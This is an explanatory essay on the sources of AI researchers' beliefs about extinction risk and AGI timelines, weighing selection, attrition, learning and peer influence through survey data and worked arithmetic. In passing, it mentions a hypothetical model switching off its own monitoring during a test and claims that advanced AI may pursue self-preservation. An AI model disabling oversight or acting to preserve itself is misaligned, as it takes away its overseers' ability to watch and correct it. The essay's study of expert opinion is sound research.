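# Why AI researchers believe what they do: selection, learning and peer influence

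## How a group comes to hold distinctive beliefs

AI researchers disagree about how soon machines will match human abilities (their "AI timelines") and about how dangerous such machines would be. Many express the danger as the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. This is called an extinction-risk estimate, or "p(doom)" in the field's slang. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate is 99%, with the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, who regards the probability as effectively zero.

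The disagreement partly depends on what researchers work on. AI safety researchers, who try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, worry far more than colleagues who build or study AI for other purposes. Field asked AI experts whether people generally overstate the catastrophic risks. The safety researchers disagreed firmly, while academics and industry staff leaned slightly towards agreement, though fewer than a dozen safety researchers answered.

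A gap like this could have arisen in several ways. People may have gone into safety work because they were already worried. The work may have taught them something that other researchers have missed, or they may have picked up the prevailing opinion from their colleagues. Unworried people may also have joined and later left. Any of these could produce the same gap in a survey today, but they give an outsider quite different reasons to trust or discount the group's opinion.

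### Entry, exit and change

Psychologists face a similar problem in explaining why people in the same occupation tend to have similar personalities. *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025) distinguishes attraction and selection (similar people join), attrition (people who fit poorly leave) and socialization (the work changes those who stay). Beliefs need a somewhat finer scheme because, unlike personality traits, they can be mistaken, so it matters whether evidence produced the change.

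Selection on entry means that a group differs from outsiders because its members already differed when they joined. Part of this is self-selection. For example, a student who fears an AI catastrophe is more likely to apply for a safety job than one who finds the idea silly. The other part is gatekeeping, as when a fellowship committee prefers applicants who take catastrophic risk seriously.

Self-selection can strongly shape a group's beliefs. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University began, the median audience member already put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at around 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median among AI researchers two years earlier was 5%. Differences in wording and timing probably explain some of the gap, but nothing said at the event could have contributed to it. The research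 group AI Impacts applies the same idea to timelines in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*. People who expect fast progress seem more likely to enter AI, and even more likely to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. In a collection of past predictions, AGI researchers expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers. AI Impacts concedes that expertise could explain the difference just as well.

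Selective exit shifts a group's average view because people with certain views leave. For example, a safety researcher who comes to think the danger is small may move to ordinary product work. The most worried people can also leave. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the top companies were gambling with humanity's future. A departure like this lowers the average level of worry among those who remain, if only slightly. But some people with strong views stay. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that Evan Hubinger, a current Anthropic employee who works on alignment, echoed Coxon's concerns and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%.

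Learning is a change of belief caused by evidence or argument that the person has weighed. An engineer learns when she sees a model switch off its own monitoring during a test, thinks through what a more capable model could do, and raises her estimate of the risk. Socialization is a change of belief caused by colleagues' views, approval or expectations, apart from the evidence they pass on. A new employee may notice that low estimates produce an awkward silence at lunch, start giving higher ones, and eventually believe them. Occupational psychologists use "socialization" more broadly, for any change that happens in and because of the work, so they would also count the engineer's case.

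Deference, adopting a belief because someone trusted holds it, falls between learning and peer influence. The economist Ezra Karger gives an example in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He helped to run a tournament in which subject experts debated catastrophic risks with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. One expert based his forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. That goes a little too far, because the judgement of someone who has studied a question well is evidence, just as a diagnosis is evidence for a patient who cannot read the scan. Deference therefore counts as learning to the extent that the trusted person's view is good evidence. It becomes misleading when forty people defer to the same book and an observer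 counts them as forty independent opinions.

Finally, a period effect is a change that reaches everyone at about the same time. The usual example from AI is the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey by Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, found that researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task 13 years sooner than respondents had expected a year before. Surveys that repeat their questions can detect such a shift after a major event, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, although the timing alone does not prove that the event caused it. A period effect that moves all researchers equally does not change the gap between safety researchers and the rest.

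### Splitting a gap into parts

An invented example shows how entry, exit and later change add up. Suppose that safety researchers today average an extinction-risk estimate of 20% and other AI researchers 5%. Suppose also that all of them had answered the same question in a survey years earlier, before any of them took up safety work. Those who later joined the safety field averaged 12% in that survey, and the others averaged 4%. Some of the joiners have since left. Those who stayed had averaged 14% in the early survey.

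| Invented figures | Safety researchers | Other AI researchers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before entry, everyone who later joined | 12% | 4% | 8 |
| Before entry, only those who later stayed | 14% | 4% | 10 |
| Today | 20% | 5% | 15 |

Entry accounts for 8 points, since the joiners already differed by that much. Exit adds 2, because the leavers had been less worried than the stayers. (If a quarter of the joiners left, the leavers must have averaged 6%.) After entry, the stayers rose by 6 points, from 14% to 20%, while the other researchers rose by 1, a difference of 5 points.

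In symbols, let J stand for the average of all joiners, S for that of the stayers and O for that of the other researchers, with 0 for the early survey and 1 for today:

S₁ − O₁ = (J₀ − O₀) + (S₀ − J₀) + [(S₁ − S₀) − (O₁ − O₀)]

15 = 8 + 2 + 5

The equation holds for any figures because the intermediate terms cancel, so reading any part of it as the effect of a particular cause requires further assumptions.

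A cross-sectional survey, which questions each person once, yields only the bottom row of the table. The 15 points would be the same whether entry into the field had produced all of them or none. Rossetti and colleagues raise this objection to snapshots of personality within occupations. To avoid the problem, they used German data that followed the same people from 2005 to 2017, with separate samples of joiners, stayers and leavers. Even the 15-point figure may be wrong if the people who answer the survey differ from those who do not. This non-response bias is separate from selection into the field. Karger told 80,000 Hours that three superforecasters declined to join his tournament because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. He also suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the problem to take part.

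To attribute the 5 points to entering the field, we need a stronger assumption, that the stayers would have changed by 1 point, like the other researchers, if they had never entered. One reason to doubt this is that somebody who already puts the risk at 14% probably follows the subject more closely than somebody at 4%, and may react more strongly to the next alarming result wherever they work. Some of the 5 points would then come from a period effect that was larger among worried researchers, rather than from entering the field.

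The estimate also depends on whether changes are measured in points or as proportions. The other researchers went from 4% to 5%, a rise of 1 point, or a quarter. If the stayers would also have risen by a quarter outside the field, they would have reached 17.5% anyway, and only 2.5 points of their rise could be attributed to the field. The averages don't show which comparison is right.

People leaving the field cause a less obvious problem, because they may leave over opinions they formed after joining, and the 2 points reflect only what they believed before. In another invented example, forty people join, all with estimates of 14%. Over the next few years, half of them drift up to 20% and half drift down to 8%, so the average is still 14%. Then the twenty with lower estimates resign. A researcher who compares the remaining twenty with their own earlier answers will find a rise of 6 points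 and may attribute it to working in the field, even though the average for all forty did not change. Movement into safety work also distorts the comparison group, because a machine-learning researcher who becomes alarmed and switches removes a high estimate from that group's average and adds it to the safety researchers' average.

Even if measured accurately, the 5 points combine what people learned, what they accepted in deference to others and what they absorbed from the people around them.

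### Learning before joining, and learning from colleagues

Selection on entry can be as reasonable a source of the gap as later change, because a person may learn an argument first and join because of it. A student might come across instrumental convergence, the claim that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all tend to pursue certain sub-goals such as self-preservation. She spends a month trying to refute it, fails, raises her estimate from 3% to 15% and applies for a safety fellowship. Her high estimate counts towards entry because she held it before she arrived, even though she reached it by weighing an argument. The table would look the same whether the 8 points in the invented example came entirely from people like her or entirely from people with a gloomy temperament.

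The same uncertainty about which came first affects evidence on what people know. Field found that experts familiar with instrumental convergence were somewhat less inclined to call the risks overstated, and he suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. He may well be right, but worried people also have more reason to read the safety literature, so a single survey would find the same correlation if the worry had come first.

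A group can also influence people before they join it. Sociologists use the term anticipatory socialization for the way people take on the attitudes of a group they expect to join. Trainor (2008), in *Attitudes and opportunities*, used a national survey of American high school seniors and a sample of students entering the US Naval Academy, and found both self-selection and anticipatory socialization in their attitudes to military work. An aspiring safety researcher who has spent two years on the field's online forums, hoping for a job, is in much the same position as those entering students. If researchers first survey him just before he enters the field, they will mistake the effects of socialization for selection.

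Influence from colleagues after entry is equally hard to classify, because colleagues pass on evidence as well as approval. Suppose two newcomers to the same office each put a risk from AI at 10%, and a year later both put it at 20%, close to the office average. A senior colleague showed one of them a series of unpublished experiments, and she checked the results herself. The other noticed which opinions went with promotion. A study that recorded only their estimates and their office would not show this difference. The first newcomer could still end up with too high an estimate, however honestly she weighs what she sees, if people in the office circulate the experiments with alarming results and forget the others.

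### Why the cause matters

Outsiders who cannot judge the technical arguments often look at how many experts agree, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the experts came to agree. Suppose, for illustration, that any researcher who studies a yes-or-no question gets it right 70% of the time, whichever answer is correct. Each independent "yes" then multiplies the odds in favour of yes by 70/30, or about 2.3. Ten researchers who study the question separately and all say yes multiply the odds by roughly 4,800, but if nine of them copied the tenth, the factor is only about 2.3.

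If an institute hired ten researchers because they had answered yes to a question, their agreement is not evidence that the answer is yes, provided the applicant pool was large enough to contain ten such people whatever the truth. This holds even if each of them reasoned carefully. We would also need to know how many others studied the question and said no. Ten yeses would be strong evidence if nobody had said no, but would leave the odds unchanged if ten others had.

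Real groups fall somewhere between these cases. AI Impacts observes that sorting people into groups by their opinions introduces no bias in itself, but bias arises when one group then supplies most of the predictions the public hears. The discount for selection also applies to people who are less worried about AI. Those who expected AI to end badly had a reason not to build it, so selection may partly explain the low estimates of the risk among researchers who did.

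## What single surveys show about who believes what

In October 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers from across the field when machines would overtake humans and how that might turn out. Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a journal two years later. They had tried to reach everyone who published a paper in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues. About 18,500 of their emails arrived, and 2,778 people (15%) answered. Respondents were offered $50. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people worried about risk would have no special reason to open the survey.

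### How much risk researchers see

The survey asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will one day exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%. Nearly all respondents also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

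| What respondents estimated | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome of HLMI | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 51% |

Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Its median estimate was nevertheless twice as high, although the last column shows that the answers to the two questions differed only slightly. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median is 5% when 47% of a group give at least 10%, and 10% when 51% do. A few people's answers can therefore make one group's median twice another's.

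The survey covers people who publish at these six venues, where the leading AI companies now publish less than they used to. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the next round, says the survey team believes its survey probably under-represents researchers at those companies.

There is much less evidence on what safety researchers estimate. In May 2021, 44 people who worked on long-term AI risk, at organisations such as OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated the probability that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Their median estimate was 30%, which is not directly comparable with the 5% above because a drastically worse future need not involve extinction. The answers included both 2% and 96%, so any pressure to conform in this small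 field had not produced agreement.

### Who answers

A survey that every AI researcher answered would have no non-response bias, but selection into the field would still affect its results. It would cover only people who had chosen to work on AI and had found someone to train or hire them.

Survey results could depend heavily on the people who didn't respond. In the AI Impacts survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Since only 15% of those contacted responded, these people make up about 9% of everyone contacted. The true share could therefore range from 9%, if all the nonrespondents would have given less than 5%, to 94%, if all of them would have given 5% or more. Neither extreme is plausible, but any narrower range depends on an assumption about how closely nonrespondents resemble respondents.

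AI Impacts tried to check for non-response bias by comparing public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. This probably has little effect on the main result, because the median extinction-risk estimate was 5% in both industry and academia. People from Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond. Respondents who had studied there gave higher estimates, so this under-representation would, if anything, lower the overall figure. However, the comparisons covered characteristics such as gender, region and career stage, and did not directly test whether non-respondents held different opinions.

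AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which Katja Grace published in October 2025, addresses opinions more directly. Grace accepts that safety researchers are probably keener than others to take part. However, most safety researchers would presumably say that they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% of respondents chose that answer. She also argues that if the extinction questions had put unconcerned people off, those people would have dropped out on reaching them, but 95% of those who started the survey finished it.

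Her best argument is that the median extinction-risk estimate was still 5% when she left out everyone who had given the subject even a moderate amount of thought. The people who remained had at most discussed it a few times, so safety enthusiasts cannot have produced the 5% figure.

This does not settle whether dismissive researchers declined to take part. Someone who finds talk of human-level machines silly might well delete an email about the future of AI progress, and would probably also have given the subject little thought. AI Impacts invited non-respondents to its 2024 survey to explain why they had declined, but only twelve gave a reason. Two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down.

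### Place of study

Of the characteristics in the AI Impacts data, place of undergraduate study comes closest to one that people had before they entered the field. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Their median extinction-risk estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. But when respondents divided 100% among the five long-run outcomes, the median for "extremely bad" was 5% wherever they had studied, so the evidence for a difference in perceived risk is weak.

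The difference in timelines looks better supported. Sandkühler and colleagues report that in 2016, 2022 and 2023, people who had studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those who had studied in North America.

If the difference is real, it may have existed before anyone entered the field. Students in Asia may already have been more optimistic about technology, or AI may have attracted optimists more strongly there than elsewhere. Learning could also explain the difference, if universities and employers in Asia showed researchers evidence of rapid progress that others did not see. So could socialization, if many of these researchers still work in Asia among colleagues who take fast progress for granted.

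If researchers who moved from Asia to North America held the same views as those who stayed, their present colleagues would be an unlikely explanation for those views, although people who emigrate may be unusual to begin with. Surveying students in their first week at university, including students of other subjects, would help show what people believed before they entered the field. Place of study alone cannot show this, because a computer science degree already involves several years of lectures and classmates. If new students showed no regional difference, the next step would be to check whether those who later diverged had met different evidence or only different opinions.

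### Time in the field

Seniority made little difference to perceived risk. Among researchers with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share fell slightly with time in the current field, from 54% of those with at least five years' experience to 48% of those with at least twenty. If working on AI gradually made people more worried, the share might be expected to rise with experience.

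The decline, if it is more than noise, has several possible explanations. People who joined AI around 2000, before the present boom, may already have been different from recent recruits when they arrived. Worried veterans may have left research, or at least stopped publishing at these six venues. Those who remained may have learned from two decades of failed predictions to distrust dramatic forecasts. They may also have spent those decades among colleagues who found talk of extinction embarrassing.

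A single survey cannot separate length of experience from date of entry, since everyone with twenty years' experience in 2023 had entered the field by 2003. Separating the two would require surveying the same people again. If the newcomers of 2023 kept their estimates as they grew older, the decline with experience would reflect differences between generations of recruits. If their estimates fell while those of similar people outside the field did not, something about the work would be a more likely cause. A further comparison could then show whether estimates fell as much among people who worked alone as among those in large, sceptical departments.

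### Prior thought about the risks

The median estimate of extinction risk was 9% among respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 5% among those who had thought about them little or very little. On the question with five outcomes, however, both groups had a median of 5% for "extremely bad".

One table in the paper's appendix makes the difference look far larger. In it, 71% of the people who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with only 34% of those who had thought little about it. These figures cannot be right, because they imply that the two groups together gave about 1,000 such answers. That is nearly all such answers in the whole survey, even though roughly another 1,000 respondents had given the subject a moderate amount of thought. Two entries in the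 table were probably swapped. If so, the figures should be 41% and 34%.

Sandkühler and colleagues are cautious about the cause. They write that more thought should improve someone's predictions, but that people may also think a lot about a subject because it already worries them. That would be selection in who takes up the topic rather than in who enters AI. There is also a social explanation, because people rarely think about AI risk in isolation. Someone who attends a reading group on the subject hears the arguments and also learns what the other members expect a sensible person to conclude.

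In the appendix, people who had thought more also gave a higher probability to extremely good outcomes, with a median of 15% compared with 10%. Prior worry would not produce that difference, so it is probably not the whole explanation. A better explanation is that people who expect AI to become very powerful find it more interesting to think about and also expect larger consequences, both good and bad.

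An experiment could rule out prior interest as an explanation by randomly assigning people to study the arguments. To separate learning from socialization, some participants could study the arguments alone while others studied the same material in a group whose opinions they could see. If only those who studied in a group changed their estimates, the arguments themselves would explain little of the change.

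### Safety researchers and their concepts

Field's survey of 111 experts compared safety researchers with people in academia and industry. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
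| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The three groups gave similar answers on whether advanced AI would develop a drive to preserve itself. They disagreed much more about whether people could switch such a system off, and about whether AGI was close enough to matter. This suggests that the disagreement about risk is more about timelines and control than about the motives of future machines.

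About ten safety researchers took part, but all nine of their published averages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven rated the statements. Seven people are too few to represent the profession. If one of them had answered 5 instead of 2 on the first statement, the average would have been 2.00 instead of 1.57, though the gap would still be large.

Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the study. They had passed the same admissions process and had probably heard many of the same talks and eaten many meals together. Selection, learning and socialization would all tend to make their answers similar. The fellowship could start to separate these causes by surveying all its applicants before choosing among them, and again a year later. Differences between applicants and other young researchers in the first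 survey would point to selection. If the fellows' views then diverged from those of rejected applicants who had been rated almost as highly, the fellowship itself would be the likely cause. Comparing fellows who had read the same papers but lived and worked with different people would help to show whether the people around them also influenced their views.

The link that Field found between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the first statement was weak, with a correlation of −0.23. Squaring it shows that familiarity accounts, in a statistical sense, for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Just 21% of participants knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.)

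The calculation includes every group, so the safety researchers may account for much of the correlation. They knew the concept and firmly rejected the statement, so even a few of them would strengthen it. A correlation among academics alone would be more informative.

Even that would not show whether the worry or the reading came first. To find out, someone would have to record people's opinions before they encountered the concept of instrumental convergence. Knowing the term may also be partly a sign of belonging to a community, something people pick up along with the community's opinions. Asking participants to explain the argument and name its weakest step would test this better than asking whether they know the term. If knowing the term is mainly a sign of membership, people who know it but cannot explain the argument should be as worried as those who can.

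Field also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about standard machine-learning concepts, such as Markov random fields. The correlations don't establish Field's point about unfamiliarity, or the opposite conclusion a sceptic could draw, that worry comes from not knowing how real systems work. The short readings on AI risk that Field gave participants barely changed their opinions.

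### Naming a worry and giving a probability

A survey from University College London (UCL) seems to contradict the AI Impacts results. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses responses collected from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. Of the 3,718 who answered the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the loss of jobs (7.1%) all came up more often.

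Both surveys can be right. A researcher who gives human extinction a 5% chance and regards a flood of fake news as almost certain could tell AI Impacts "5%" and the UCL team "misinformation". If every researcher answered this way, the median extinction-risk estimate would be 5%, and nobody would name extinction as their main worry.

Many of AI Impacts' respondents probably do resemble her. Asked to rate eleven worrying scenarios, 86% said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a similar pattern among 272 experts. When they named their top three concerns from a list of 24 risks, no more than 26.8% named any one risk. Yet the panel judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, but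 also $100 billion in losses.

The 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. Ananya Karanam, who did most of this by hand, acknowledges in her article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. "Alignment and control" and "disempowerment" were separate categories, with 4.0% and 1.0% of answers. Some respondents in these two categories may have meant the permanent disempowerment that AI Impacts groups with extinction. The three categories together cover at most 8.4% of answers, because one answer could fall into several. So extinction does not preoccupy most AI researchers, but the UCL survey does not show whether they consider it negligible.

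The two teams have criticised each other's methods. AI Impacts points out that the UCL survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for its own, and that the UCL team reports no attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias and apparently discarded 20% of the completed surveys. The UCL paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The team invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses, which is 4.3%. It paid nobody to take part, and it acknowledges that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. The discarded surveys may be less of a problem, since the team kept only those with a "yes" on the consent form. A lower response rate leaves more room for bias, but we can't infer from that alone whether worried or unworried people are missing.

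O'Donovan and colleagues object to forecasting surveys on different grounds. They argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how diverse and uncertain their opinions are. They also note that the organisation behind the AI Impacts survey focuses on existential risk.

The objection about forecasting has some merit. AI Impacts itself warns that its respondents are not expert forecasters, and their answers depended heavily on the wording of the questions. When AI Impacts asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, the combined answer was 17 years away. When it asked for the probability of HLMI by certain years, the answers implied 34 years. The objection about diversity seems weaker, because AI Impacts publishes the whole range of answers and also asked about misinformation, inequality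 and several other harms.

Answers that people make up on the spot are a bigger problem than poor forecasts when explaining why researchers disagree. A wrong forecast can still be a sincere belief that selection, learning or colleagues helped to form. But some of the respondents who gave extinction a 5% chance had also said that they could not remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines, so they may have had no such belief before the survey. The UCL question partly avoids this problem because people had to supply the worry themselves.

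The UCL survey also found that respondents' beliefs about AGI correlated with their worries about it. About half (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not believe in AGI. The non-believers were more likely to worry about hype (10%, compared with 2%).

The beliefs that AGI is coming and that it is dangerous are likely to be related, since a person who thinks that AGI will never exist has no reason to fear it. Researchers may learn about the danger by first becoming convinced that AGI is coming and then working out what it could do. But some may have chosen a career in AI because the prospect of AGI already excited or frightened them, and so arrived with both beliefs. Others may have joined a laboratory where everyone took both for granted. A general difference between companies and universities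 is unlikely to explain the link, because Karanam reports that about the same share named existential risk in each, though individual laboratories could still differ. Asking newcomers about both beliefs when they arrive, and again after a striking advance in AI, would help distinguish these explanations. Learning would be the most natural one if those whom the advance convinced about AGI then became more worried, even where their colleagues did not.

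## Surveys that follow researchers over time

Suppose a gloomy researcher always puts the risk from AI 10 points higher than a cheerful colleague with the same experience would. In a single survey, we can't distinguish those 10 points from worry she picked up at work. But if she answers 25% this year and 28% in three years, her gloominess adds 10 points to both answers and cancels out when we subtract one from the other. The effects of her schooling and her reasons for joining the field cancel out in the same way, leaving a change of 3 points since the first survey.

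More generally, we can treat a person's answer as a sum:

answer = F + P + C + N

F stands for everything fixed about the person, P for period effects, which move everyone, C for what this person in particular has learned or absorbed so far, and N for noise. Subtracting the first answer from the second gives:

change = (P₂ − P₁) + (C₂ − C₁) + (N₂ − N₁)

F cancels out, provided that fixed traits add the same amount to both answers. P and C remain, and we cannot separate them with a panel made up entirely of AI researchers. If every panel member's estimate rises by 3 points after the release of ChatGPT, we need a comparison with people outside the field to tell whether working in AI made any difference. C also still combines learning with socialization.

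Answers are noisy because few people remember the number they gave three years ago, and many make up a new one. In a large group these errors mostly cancel out, but they can mislead anyone who looks only at the extremes. The people who gave the earliest dates for human-level AI in the first survey will include some who happened to give an earlier date than they usually would. This group's average date will be later in the second survey, even if none of them has changed their mind.

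Dropout is less harmful in a panel than in two separate surveys, because both of the panel's averages come from the same people. It still biases the result if the views of those who answer again have changed differently from the views of those who don't. For example, a researcher who lost faith in AI and left the field is unlikely to fill in a second questionnaire.

### The researchers who answered in 2016 and 2019

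In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report what they believe was the first attempt to ask the same researchers about AI progress twice. They wrote to all 352 people who had answered AI Impacts' first survey in 2016. Just over three years after that survey, 84 (24%) replied. After exclusions, the team could match the forecasts of 49 people, 14% of the original group, to the ones they had made in 2016.

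These 49 people saw the same definition of HLMI both times. In 2016, their combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2062, which was 46 years away. In 2019, the date was 2076, which was 57 years away. The change was not statistically significant.

Whether 49 people are enough depends on how much individual changes vary. If s is the standard deviation of those changes, the average change has a standard error of s/√49, or s/7. A conventional test calls a shift significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true shift of exactly that size would pass the test only about half the time, because chance makes the measured shift too small as often as too large. To pass 80% of the time, the true shift has to be 0.84 standard errors bigger, which makes 2.8 in total:

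2.8 × s/√49 = 0.4s

If the standard deviation were 50 years, the panel could reliably detect only a shift of 20 years or more. Detecting a shift of 5 years would take 784 people, more than twice as many as answered the 2016 survey. These figures are approximate because the published dates come from combined probability curves rather than a simple average. The panel's results are therefore consistent with either no change or a sizeable shift towards later dates.

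Only 14% of those who replied had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not, and researchers who studied in Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner. However, when Zhang and colleagues considered several characteristics together, none significantly predicted who replied. A shortage of people who had studied in Asia could make the panel's dates later in both years. It could explain why the second date was later than the first only if the 303 people who did not reply had changed their minds differently from the 49 who did.

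Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new group, authors from two leading conferences in 2018. The 289 people whose forecasts they used gave a 50% date of 2060, against 2058 for the whole 2016 sample. These separate cross-sections are probably a more precise guide to the average than the panel, despite containing different people. Let ρ be the correlation between a person's two answers and σ the standard deviation of answers in each survey:

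standard error of the change in a panel of n people = σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n)

standard error of the difference between two separate samples of m people = σ√(2/m)

With n = 49 and m = 300, the panel is more precise only if ρ exceeds 1 − 49/300, or about 0.84. Few people are likely to be that consistent over three years when forecasting a date several decades away.

But the two cross-sections used different definitions. The 2016 question covered every task, whereas the new group in 2019 was asked about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That easier standard should produce an earlier date. If the new group had answered the 2016 question, their date might well have been later than 2060, and the cross-sections would have moved in the same direction as the panel. Zhang and colleagues conclude that forecasts of HLMI were stable,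 but the change in definition could be hiding a shift toward later dates.

The form of the question can matter as much as the definition. As in AI Impacts' surveys, people in the 2019 cross-section who estimated the number of years until HLMI gave shorter timelines than those who estimated its probability. Zhang and colleagues put the difference at 57%, but their coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale, so the timelines were about 43% shorter. They warn that none of the significant results in this analysis would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the panel, they avoided the effect of question form by comparing people who had answered the same form both times.

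While forecast dates for HLMI stayed the same or moved later, those for particular achievements moved earlier. Respondents in the 2019 cross-section gave earlier dates than the 2016 sample for 13 of 18 milestones. They expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the earlier survey. Their forecasts were earlier even though the 2019 question required somebody to have achieved the milestone publicly, whereas the 2016 question required only that it be feasible. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent advances in language models may account for the bestseller forecast, which would be an example of learning.

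Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the dates researchers gave for AI milestones and the dates they gave for HLMI. The two should have been correlated if researchers worked out their HLMI dates from what they expected of particular systems. A researcher could therefore learn a good deal about language models without changing her HLMI date, perhaps because she has never connected the two, or because she thinks the last few human abilities will be the hardest to automate.

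### AI Impacts' repeated surveys

AI Impacts has run its survey four times. It published the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, although respondents answered in December 2024. Portfolio gives the date from that round.

| Survey | Respondents | Publication venues | 50% date for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2 | 2060 | 38 |
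| 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 6 | 2042 | 18 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, whereas the 13-year fall that Grace and colleagues report implies 2060. The 2016 date is 2061 here and 2058 in the study by Zhang and colleagues, although both come from the same answers. The 2016 survey team fitted a curve to each person's answers, giving the probability that HLMI would have arrived by each year. They then averaged these curves and took the year when the average reached 50%. Zhang and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve, but used the median of each of its two parameters across respondents. This choice moved the date by three years, more than researchers' forecasts moved between 2016 and 2022. The method is still under discussion. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces a report by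 Tom Adamczewski that revises the earlier analysis and provides code for trying alternatives.

The 13-year fall between 2022 and 2023 is too big for a detail of this kind to explain easily. Only 14 months separated the two surveys, and AI Impacts says it has kept its questions almost identical from year to year. Researchers clearly moved towards earlier dates, but how far they moved depends on the question. AI Impacts also asks when every occupation will become fully automatable, which sounds much the same as HLMI, but the 50% date for that fell by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. In the December 2024 survey it fell again, to 2098, which was still 56 years later than the date for HLMI.

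The people who received the survey changed too. In 2023 AI Impacts began inviting authors from six venues instead of two, and over the years it has experimented with details such as the size of the payment. The response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, when 2,052 of the 19,874 people contacted answered. The team then removed several hundred people it had invited by mistake. If mainly sceptics had stopped replying, the predicted date would have become earlier even if nobody had changed their mind.

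### Whether newcomers could explain the fall

AI research has grown quickly, so the fall might also reflect cohort replacement, with newcomers who expect HLMI soon taking the place of leavers who did not. Simple arithmetic can test this. Let r be the share of the pool that turned over between the surveys, A the average date among the arrivals and D the average date among the departed. If nobody who stayed changed their mind, the average moves by:

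change = r × (A − D)

This calculation assumes that 30% of the pool turned over between 2022 and 2023. To lower the average by 13 years, the newcomers would have to expect HLMI about 43 years (13/0.3) earlier than the people who left. If the people who left had expected it in 2060, like everyone else, the newcomers would have to expect it in 2017, six years before they took the survey.

Real differences between groups of researchers are much smaller. Those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. If newcomers expected it 11 years earlier than the people they replaced, a turnover of 30% would make the forecast date only about 3 years earlier.

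The true turnover may have been higher than 30%. A researcher who doesn't publish at any of the venues in the relevant year drops out of the pool, and the move from two venues to six added many people at once.

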